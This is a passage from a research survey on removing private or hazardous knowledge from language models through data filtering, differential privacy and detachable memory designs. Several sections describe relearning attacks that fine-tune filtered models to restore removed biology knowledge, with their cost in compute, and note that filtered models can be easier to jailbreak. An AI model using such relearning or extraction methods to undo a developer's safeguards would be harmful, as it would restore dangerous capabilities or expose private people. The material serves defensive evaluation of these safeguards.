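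In practice, the researchers erred on the side of removing too much. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document that matched the list from the training data of their two main filtered models. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of one model, where it kept about half of the matching documents.

The standard test for the knowledge being filtered out offers four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not lower their scores on common sense, reading or 53 academic subjects outside biology.

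### The relearning test

A low score could mean that the weights lack the knowledge, or only that the model fails to state it. The relearning test is meant to distinguish the two by checking whether a little further training brings the knowledge back faster than expected if the weights lacked it.

Training a model on unrelated text can show whether its weights still hold the missing biology. If the biology comes back, the weights must have held it, because the new text can't have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test with ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on them quickly restored the biology in models that had learned it and then been treated to suppress it, but the filtered models did not improve.

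The researchers also ran a harsher version of the attack, training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed biology. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models given the best treatments after pretraining. More training could still overcome that resistance. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a few thousand more steps would have needed little extra computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part for an attacker would be finding good text to train on, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

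Resistance to relearning does very little to protect a private person's phone number, because anyone who can train the number back into a model already has it. The relearning test is still useful to the number's owner as evidence of whether the number is in the weights.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document because of two sentences wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens out of the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

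To label the tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the marks to neighboring tokens to cover whole phrases. This took too much computation to run on the full corpus, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

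They then compared two ways of filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder. Take the sentence "The nurse gave her insulin before lunch." Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "insulin", but the word is still in the input when the model learns to predict "before lunch", so it may learn something about how people use the word. Removal prevents this but leaves the text with placeholders where words were.

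With either method, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. Biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected. When asked open questions about health, the filtered models rarely said anything useful and often gave false information in place of the missing knowledge. For example, one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also estimated that their largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

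The 7,000-fold figure measures how poorly the model predicts medical text, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine again. The relearning test counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. The largest model trained with token removal needed about 13 times as many as one treated with a well-known unlearning method. With loss masking the multiple was about 3, and with document filtering it was 1.5. The gap between removal and loss masking suggests that models learn from tokens they read but are not trained to predict.

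### Training against the excluded data

Filtering normally discards the documents it removes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them for gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making each next token less probable. Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents by how medical they were, removed the top 20% of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on documents from the top 5%.

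The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much text as document filtering alone, with little loss of general performance. It reduced biology performance more than document filtering did but less than token removal did.

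The protection is thin in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about twenty books, or 0.01% of the model's training data, and every method in the table failed within the test's budget. The figure is far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and some of the quick recovery may come from learning how such papers are written. After a longer attack, the DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, although by then it scored no lower than the token-filtered one.

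Reverse training also doesn't aim for the ideal result, a model that never saw the material. If it made a person's real address much less probable than wrong ones, someone with a short list of addresses might identify the real one by its unusually low probability. Glarou and Jaggi worked with medicine, so it is an open question whether this would happen with addresses.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

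A filtered model may invent an answer, so its developer will often want it to refuse as well. Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes that harder. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that after safety training their filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model may need some experience of harmful material to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge, but not for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents.

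Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The type of filter therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a filter is used at all.

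Their explanation is that refusing a removed subject only requires the model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to refuse because it uses familiar words in a bad way. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set a separate rule for each. If they are right, details about a person may be even harder to refuse, since a stranger's name and address usually consist of common names, common street names and digits.

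### From a field to a single person

All of these experiments removed a whole field of knowledge, and none tried to remove one named person's details from pages scattered across the web, which most privacy requests would require.

The biology filter deleted 8% of all documents without measurable harm to the model's performance on other subjects, and deleting every page that names a particular plumber would remove far less text. But those pages are hard to find. A program can search for his phone number if it allows for different spacing and country codes. It will miss pages that call him only "the plumber opposite the station", and a search for his name will also return pages about other people who share it.

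A model can memorize a fact from the few pages a filter misses. If the plumber's number is on 300 pages and the filter catches 95% of them, 15 copies remain, and 16 copies were enough for one of the Hubble models to complete a biography almost perfectly. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents but which learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their own token labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, with some loss of other capabilities. Filtering aggressively for one person would cause little such loss, but the filter would still have to recognize that a page is about him.

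Some facts survive because the remaining text implies them, as in the unnamed-city experiment of 2024. A filter that deletes a baker's name and address may leave a sentence that identifies the baker as the person who has run the only bakery in a certain village since 1998. To be complete, a filter would have to anticipate every inference the finished model could make. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar limit in their classifier, which marks text about medicine. That isn't always the text that contributes most to medical ability, and some influential passages may not look medical at all. Filtering worked better on larger models in their experiments, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

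Filtering also doesn't block facts that arrive in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A treatment after pretraining could block this, but no defense they tried worked against a combination of further training and a supplied text. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore repeat the plumber's number from his website, even if its developer removed the number from the training data. This means filtering protects him mainly once the number is no longer online.

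### Removing repeated text

Deduplication is the simplest method that needs no list of forbidden material. A program deletes exact or close copies of documents from the corpus. As described earlier, this makes passages with few copies harder to extract but has little effect on passages with hundreds of copies.

However, deduplication looks for repeated wording, so it can miss a fact that is repeated in different words. If the plumber's 300 pages share only the line at the foot, a program that compares whole pages would keep all of them. A program that also looks for repeated lines would catch the footer, but not a number that each page introduces in different words. Varied wording may even help the model learn, as it did with the invented events in *FictionalQA*.

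### Skipping some tokens

Goldfish loss leaves the training documents unchanged but excludes a fixed share of their tokens from the loss, so the model receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. It chooses which tokens to exclude based on the few tokens just before each one, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the token at each gap, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

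*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested goldfish loss on an 8-billion-parameter model, using passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. It scored the model's recitations with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the text reappears in the right order. After 128 exposures to the passages, a model with standard training scored above 0.95 on most of them. With goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4, even though training skipped only 2% of tokens, or about one per 50-token passage.

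How much goldfish loss slows learning depends on how many tokens it skips. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, found that a model trained with a quarter of its tokens skipped falls behind one with standard training after the same amount of text. The gap nearly disappears once both models have been trained to predict the same number of tokens. Apertus, an openly released model, was pretrained with goldfish loss, and *Apertus* (2025) reports that the method kept recitation low in tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

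Goldfish loss is less reliable when it is first applied after pretraining. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it, omitting half the tokens from the loss, while continuing to train models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages. Recitation of these pages fell to about the level of pages outside the experiment's training set, but rose slightly in the larger model. This was probably because the larger model had already memorized the omitted tokens during its original pretraining.

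Goldfish loss is better suited to keeping a model from reciting a novel than to keeping out a specific fact. The tokens it skips differ from one sentence to the next, so when a fact appears in several wordings, the model will still be trained on it in some of them. The method relies on this, because it is meant to let models learn facts without memorizing the wording. In the original paper, models trained this way did about as well on most knowledge tests as models trained the standard way. Even a model that scores low on reciting a novel has still been trained to predict 98% of the book's tokens, so a tester who corrected each wrong guess might recover much more of the text.

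### What differential privacy promises

Deduplication and goldfish loss usually reduce memorization but guarantee nothing about any particular document. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit. It compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which differs from D by one item, such as one passage. Call the training procedure M. Its result is partly random, so each possible model has some probability. Let S be any set of possible models, for example all those that give a certain phone number when asked. In the standard definition, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair of datasets and every S satisfy

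Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy.

Developers achieve this by changing each training step. For each example, the program computes how the weights would change and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the result. The size limit restricts each example's influence, and the noise hides most of what remains. The noise also hides useful information, so developers use very large batches, in which a pattern shared by many examples can outweigh the noise.

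In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, and called it the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it as their example of a privately pretrained model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. The technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a phone number without training on a given sequence, training on that sequence can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. The researchers prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when they counted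 outputs that differed slightly from the original text.

### What the guarantee costs

Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, a lot for a model of this size, or about four passes through the data. The table compares the result with Gemma 3, a similar Google model without the guarantee, and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
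|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Facts suffered most, with a score less than a third of Gemma 3's, but private training did not neatly take the facts and leave the skills. HellaSwag requires little specific knowledge, and VaultGemma lost 22 points there. (Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.)

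Like the models trained without medical data, VaultGemma tends to make false claims when it lacks knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39%, even though all the Wikipedia articles were newer than GPT-2.

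### Why repeated facts escape the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence at a time. If k sequences contain the same phone number, bounding their combined effect means applying the inequality k times, removing one sequence each time. The probability of an outcome can then grow by up to a factor of e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows as well. With ε = 2, the factor is about 55 for two sequences, 22,000 for five and 1.2 million for seven. At seven, the limit on the one-in-a-million phone number passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts how likely that number is to appear.

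A document from a single website could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training mixture, because the developers gave extra weight to their better sources. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate item. These factors are worst cases, and actual leakage will usually be far smaller, but a person who wants a guarantee can rely only on the worst case.

In Google's blog post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They say it would be better to protect all of a user's data together where it is clear which data belongs to whom. That might work for messages typed on a phone, but the web pages that mention a particular plumber belong to many people. Treating those pages as one item would require finding them all, which is the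 same problem that filtering has.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on repeated text, where its differential privacy guarantee is weakest. They gave it the first half of each of 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

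They could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on these passages, and they ran no comparison with unseen text, so the model may have predicted some of the matching text without having memorized it. That is very hard to believe of one match, where the model was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, and wrote the second half correctly. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴. Their evidence on personal details is weaker. Two of 200 simple prompts produced details that matched real people, but the prompts used common first names, so the model may have guessed.

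How often a fact must appear before a private model learns it depends heavily on ε. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts in 15 passes through the data. Without private training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none, even after 900 appearances in total. VaultGemma, at ε = 2, did learn some facts, presumably because its batches and corpus were much larger, so these thresholds don't apply directly to it. In both cases, though, whether the model learns a fact depends on how often it appears. A model trained privately on the open web could therefore miss a useful fact from an obscure manual but learn the phone number of a plumber who advertises widely.

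## Storing facts in a database or a removable part of the model

Filtering a fact out of the training data removes it for every user, and a developer who later wants it back has to train the model again. Some researchers instead store the fact where a developer can find and delete it, in a database outside the weights or in a group of weights that the developer can detach.

### Looking facts up while writing

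Zhao and colleagues proposed keeping facts such as Napoleon's birthday outside the weights, in a design they call a Large Memory Language Model. They first mark the facts in the training text. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages, inserting a lookup before each fact in the form (entity, relation) → value. For Napoleon's birthday, the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his birth date and the value is August 15, 1769.

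GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on later text that a model writing from left to right would not have seen. The researchers trained a second model to score the lookups and discarded the 10% with the highest prediction error. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining examples and ran it over the full training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

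The annotated sentence reads, in effect, "Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769." During pretraining, the loss leaves out the value inside the brackets:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_<t), summed over every token x_t except the returned values and the marker that closes the lookup

Here θ stands for the weights and x_<t for the tokens before x_t. Training teaches the model to write the query, but not to predict the date that the database returns. The date appears again in the sentence itself, and training does cover that second occurrence, but the model can copy it from a few tokens back instead of remembering it.

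When the finished model writes a query, a program compares the query's meaning with the stored entries and inserts the value of the closest one. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts "unknown". The matching has to be loose because a query may use "date of birth" when the database has "birth date", but loose matching also returns wrong entries. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, a query for the year he joined a club returned the club's name, but the model still wrote "2013".

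### What stays in the weights

Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 382 million parameters, and also trained standard models of the same sizes on the same text. One test, FActScore, measures what share of the claims in 100 generated biographies are supported by a trusted source. In another, T-REx, the model fills in a fact missing from a statement.

| Model | Parameters | FActScore | T-REx |
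|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Large Memory Language Model | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model without its database | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% |

With its database, the small model wrote biographies almost as accurate as those of Llama 2, which is 18 times larger. It also did as well as the standard model on five tests of language understanding, averaging 37.8% against 37.7%. However, random guessing would score 30.7%, so both models were so close to chance that the tests could hardly have revealed any damage.

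Without its database, the model wrote slightly less accurate biographies than the standard model, which suggests that few biographical facts are in its weights. But the standard model got only 14% of its claims right, so there wasn't much to keep out. On T-REx, the model without its database still scored about three quarters as high as the standard model. Some of its correct answers were probably guesses. For example, the model has to complete the statement that Jaideep Sahni "is an Indian" with the word "actor", and the test accepts the right word anywhere in its first five guesses. The annotating model will also have missed some facts, which then stayed in the training text as ordinary words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

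They also tested deletion with an adapted version of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the database entries for 5% of the material, the model was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never trained on it, and its other scores did not fall. The strongest unlearning method in the comparison reduced general performance. The test favored the database approach because the researchers assumed that the database covered everything the model needed to know about the invented authors.

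### An audit of deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion fact by fact ("Limited Memory" is a later name for the same design). They asked the released 382-million-parameter model each question under three conditions:

- The database was intact and the model could use it.
- They had deleted the fact, along with any entry that stated it under other names, but the model could still look things up.
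- They had made the same deletion and also switched lookup off, so a right answer had to come from the weights.

The audit covered 12,228 deletions, each pairing a fact with one of six question styles. It used the released database and twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, each with 100 to 240 facts.

The model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times, with lookup off. With lookup on, the rate depended on what else was in the database.

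| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookup on |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, facts under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar facts that have different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with other entries that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

Almost all the correct answers that survived deletion came from neighboring entries. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the lookup found an entry giving Washington as the seat of the "Government of United States", and the model still answered correctly. The program in the audit returned the closest entry even when it was a poor match. The original design returns "unknown" in that situation, so this difference may account for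 some of the surviving answers.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that how completely a fact is deleted depends more on the person who runs the database than on the model. They suggest also deleting every entry close enough in meaning to the target. That would delete the entry about the seat of government, but it might also delete the one that says New York is the country's largest city.

The 0.11% figure is good evidence that this model rarely states a deleted fact, but weaker evidence that the weights don't contain one. The audit included no relearning test, which would have required training the model further, and it took only the model's most probable answer. Calderon et al. and Davidson et al. found that models often hold facts they fail to state, or recognize an answer they cannot produce. The T-REx score of 38.5% without a database is another reason to doubt that the deleted facts are absent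 from the weights.

### Reserving neurons for a subject

A database works for facts that fit into rows, but knowledge of a whole field such as biology doesn't divide neatly that way. An alternative is to concentrate that knowledge in a known part of the network, then delete that part.

Ordinary training lets every text adjust every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of the same name that blocks or weakens some of these adjustments depending on the text. In one experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons to certain layers. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, leaving the extra ones to learn the material. After training,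 they deleted the extra neurons and fine-tuned the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage. They report that the method also works on a model with 700 million parameters.

When the researchers labeled only some of the forest stories, routing worked better than filtering out the labeled ones. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which unlabeled text on a subject tends to train the part of the network that already specializes in it. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal state. The words most closely associated with that position afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

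Absorption is useful for removing knowledge of a whole field, because nobody can label every relevant document. It could be a drawback for removing one person's details, since neurons reserved for a resident of Sacramento might also absorb knowledge about the city.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject, in this case biology, and treated each text according to its label.

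| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. General performance suffers little because the rest of the network has already been trained to work without them.

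They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, it predicted biology text less well than models trained on filtered data. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more compute. In the relearning test, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed the same amount, and one trained without only the biology articles needed 85 million. A model treated with a well-known unlearning method needed 13 million. The remaining weights therefore seem to hold about as little biology as those of a model trained on filtered data. However, both filters removed whole articles, and Rathi and Radford got much better results by filtering individual tokens.

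Selective gradient masking is most useful when labels are unreliable. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. As they left more Spanish stories unlabeled, filtering quickly became less effective, while masking lost effectiveness more slowly. However, the masked model was worse at English than the filtered one. Less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but commercial models are thousands of times larger, and the trend may not hold at that size.

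### Separating repeated texts from what they teach

A developer may want a model to learn from a novel without being able to recite it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried to achieve this by routing repeated texts to reserved neurons and all other text to the ordinary neurons. General performance suffered, partly because the ordinary neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. The ordinary neurons also came to depend on the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved neurons reduced performance further.

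The "memorization sinks" method trains a shared set of neurons on every text. In small-scale experiments, these made up 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer, and the other 30% were the sinks. Each text has an identification number that determines which sinks are active while the model trains on it, a technique called sequence-dependent dropout. By default, 30% of the sinks are active for any one text, and a repeated text activates the same ones each time.

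The method relies on models gradually losing memorized text as they train on other material. Each passage has its own set of neurons, called sinks, that are inactive for most other texts, so training on those texts erases less from them than from the shared neurons. When the passage appears again, the sinks already supply the memorized wording, so the shared neurons change less. Each text that contains a common pattern reinforces that pattern in the shared neurons. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

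Ghosal and colleagues tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between how well the models predicted the repeated stories and how well they predicted unseen ones. The models still predicted unseen stories about as well as models trained in the standard way, and at least as well as models trained without the repeats. A good deal of the memorization may remain, however, and the researchers did not test whether a determined user could still extract the stories.

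The developer also has to recognize repeats, so that each one gets the same identification number. The method tolerated inconsistent numbers for 10% of repeats but worked much less well at 50%. This makes it a poor fit for facts, which can appear in many different texts. If a plumber's phone number is on 300 differently worded pages, each page gets its own identification number. The phone number is then a pattern common to many texts, which is what the shared neurons are meant to learn.

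A developer also cannot easily delete one text, because there are far fewer sinks than texts. If the numbers spread the texts evenly, about 30% of the texts share each sink.

### Apple's detachable memories

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed at Apple and designed to fit more knowledge onto devices such as phones. It has a small "anchor" model that is always loaded and a much larger bank of weights that can stay on slower storage.

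They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by topic, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, repeating this down to a fourth level. A cluster can have its own block of weights. For each question, a program finds the closest cluster at each level and adds those clusters' blocks to the anchor as extra neurons. Each block trains only on documents from its own cluster, while the anchor trains on all of them.

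The largest version combines a 1.4-billion-parameter anchor with 153 million parameters fetched from a bank of 21.1 billion. The researchers compared it with a version that replaces the fetched parameters with one generic block of the same size for every question.

| Test | Generic block | Fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge and reading | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Specific knowledge | 51.3% | 54.9% |

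The bank hardly affects general performance, but even the specific-knowledge scores depend mostly on the anchor. The fetched blocks matter more for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements least mentioned in the training data, a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time, while the version with fetched blocks was right 83% of the time. Fetching the blocks adds about 5% to the time it takes to generate 40 tokens.

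To estimate the effect of deletion, the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, about 800 million parameters, for a 410-million-parameter anchor. Its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They call this result preliminary and say that privacy is not their focus. Even the smallest blocks in their main experiments cover about 780,000 documents each on average, so deleting one to remove a phone number would also remove a lot of other information. The anchor also trained on the page with the phone number, and none of the page's text was excluded from the loss.

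### A lookup table inside the model

Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, stores information in a table indexed by short sequences of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary model uses several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one particular person. A table could supply that result directly.

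At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a number, converts each sequence into a row number in a table. There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. To limit the confusion, Engram uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the rows they select. It then multiplies the result by a gate, α, between 0 and 1:

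α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the model's internal state at that point, k is a vector computed from the fetched rows, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Engram first scales h and k to a standard size, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the fetched information doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and the information has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table. The table improved factual recall on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 50.7%, and improved reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard even more, from 50.9% to 55.9%. They think storing common names and phrases in the table helps reasoning because the model's early layers no longer have to reconstruct them.

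When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger released model. Its Engram tables occupy 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files. Setting the tables to zero reduced accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects, from 52.4% to 15.6%, though the answers were still well formed.

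This looks like the division a developer would want, with facts in the table and reading skills elsewhere. But some of the loss may come from the sudden change, because the rest of the network never trained without the table. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues focus on the two types of test where the effect was clearest. A wrong answer could also mean that the model no longer recognizes a person's name, even though later layers still hold the facts about that person. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that recognizing names is much of what the table does. Briefly retraining the rest of the network on unrelated text, with the table still off, would help separate these explanations.

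### Deleting one fact from a table built for efficiency

Engram is designed to add capacity with little extra computation. In DeepSeek's tests, a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory slowed text generation by less than 3%. None of the Engram studies includes an attempt to delete a fact.

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, which would help because an operator can list exactly which rows a name uses. Chen and colleagues found that the rows for rare names matter most. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but after heavy compression of its tables it answered Ellen Gilchrist. The gate was small at "The" and largest at the pieces of "Pianoplayers".

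But the model looks up rows by phrase rather than by fact, so clearing the rows for "Pianoplayers" could remove other information about the novel along with its author. It would also damage any unrelated phrases that share those rows. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses sequences of up to four tokens and fetches 24 rows per position in each of two layers, so a single name involves many rows. The connection between Burgess and the novel might also remain in the rows for his name. The problem is worse for private people, because everyone called John Smith shares the same rows.

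An exact index would solve the problem of shared rows. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens. Each entry contains another model's internal state for that phrase and stays fixed during training. An operator could delete one entry without affecting the others. But most private people's names would be too rare to be in the index. When a phrase has no entry, the model falls back on an ordinary Engram table, which may hold similar information.

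On current evidence, an operator cannot delete a single fact from Engram. At best, they might remove much of what the table stores under a distinctive name, and they would still need to check the main weights.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Largest test | Main cost | Smallest practical deletion | What the main weights still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Memory Language Model | 382 million parameters from scratch; 1 billion adapted | Annotating the corpus; extra tokens for each lookup | One database entry | Enough to score 38.5% on T-REx, including guesses |
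| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | About 6% more training | A labeled subject | About as much of the subject as after filtering articles |
| Memorization Sinks | 1.7 billion parameters | Identifying repeated texts | All the sinks at once | Up to half of the measured memorization |
| Hierarchical memories | 1.4 billion parameters plus a bank of 21.1 billion | About 5% slower generation | A block covering about 780,000 documents | Most of the specific-knowledge score |
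| Engram | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 203 gigabytes of tables | Under 3% slower generation in DeepSeek's tests | Rows for a phrase, some of them shared | Enough to score 15.6% on PopQA |

Engram is the only one of these designs tested at the scale of a large commercial model, and it has no procedure for deleting facts. Large Memory Language Models allow the most precise deletion, but nobody has trained one from scratch with even a billion parameters. A much larger one might store more facts in its weights, since larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. It would also need a way to handle information that doesn't fit into an entity, a relation and a value, such as the plot of a novel or the reasons for a court's decision.

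All these methods work best when a developer adopts them before or during pretraining. Pouransari and colleagues added memory blocks to finished models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but that gives a model new knowledge without removing the knowledge already stored in its original weights.

### Who controls a stored fact

Moving a fact to a database changes who controls it but doesn't delete it. The operator can correct the fact immediately, limit who may look it up and keep a record of every query. These are advantages over storing the fact in weights, where even finding it is difficult.

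A database could make exposure worse for an obscure person, though. An ordinary model may never learn a birthday that appears on two web pages, but an annotating program can create a permanent entry from one mention. Anyone with a copy of the database can then read the birthday without an extraction attack, or search for everyone born on a certain day. A developer who wants to keep private details out would still have to filter them from the database.

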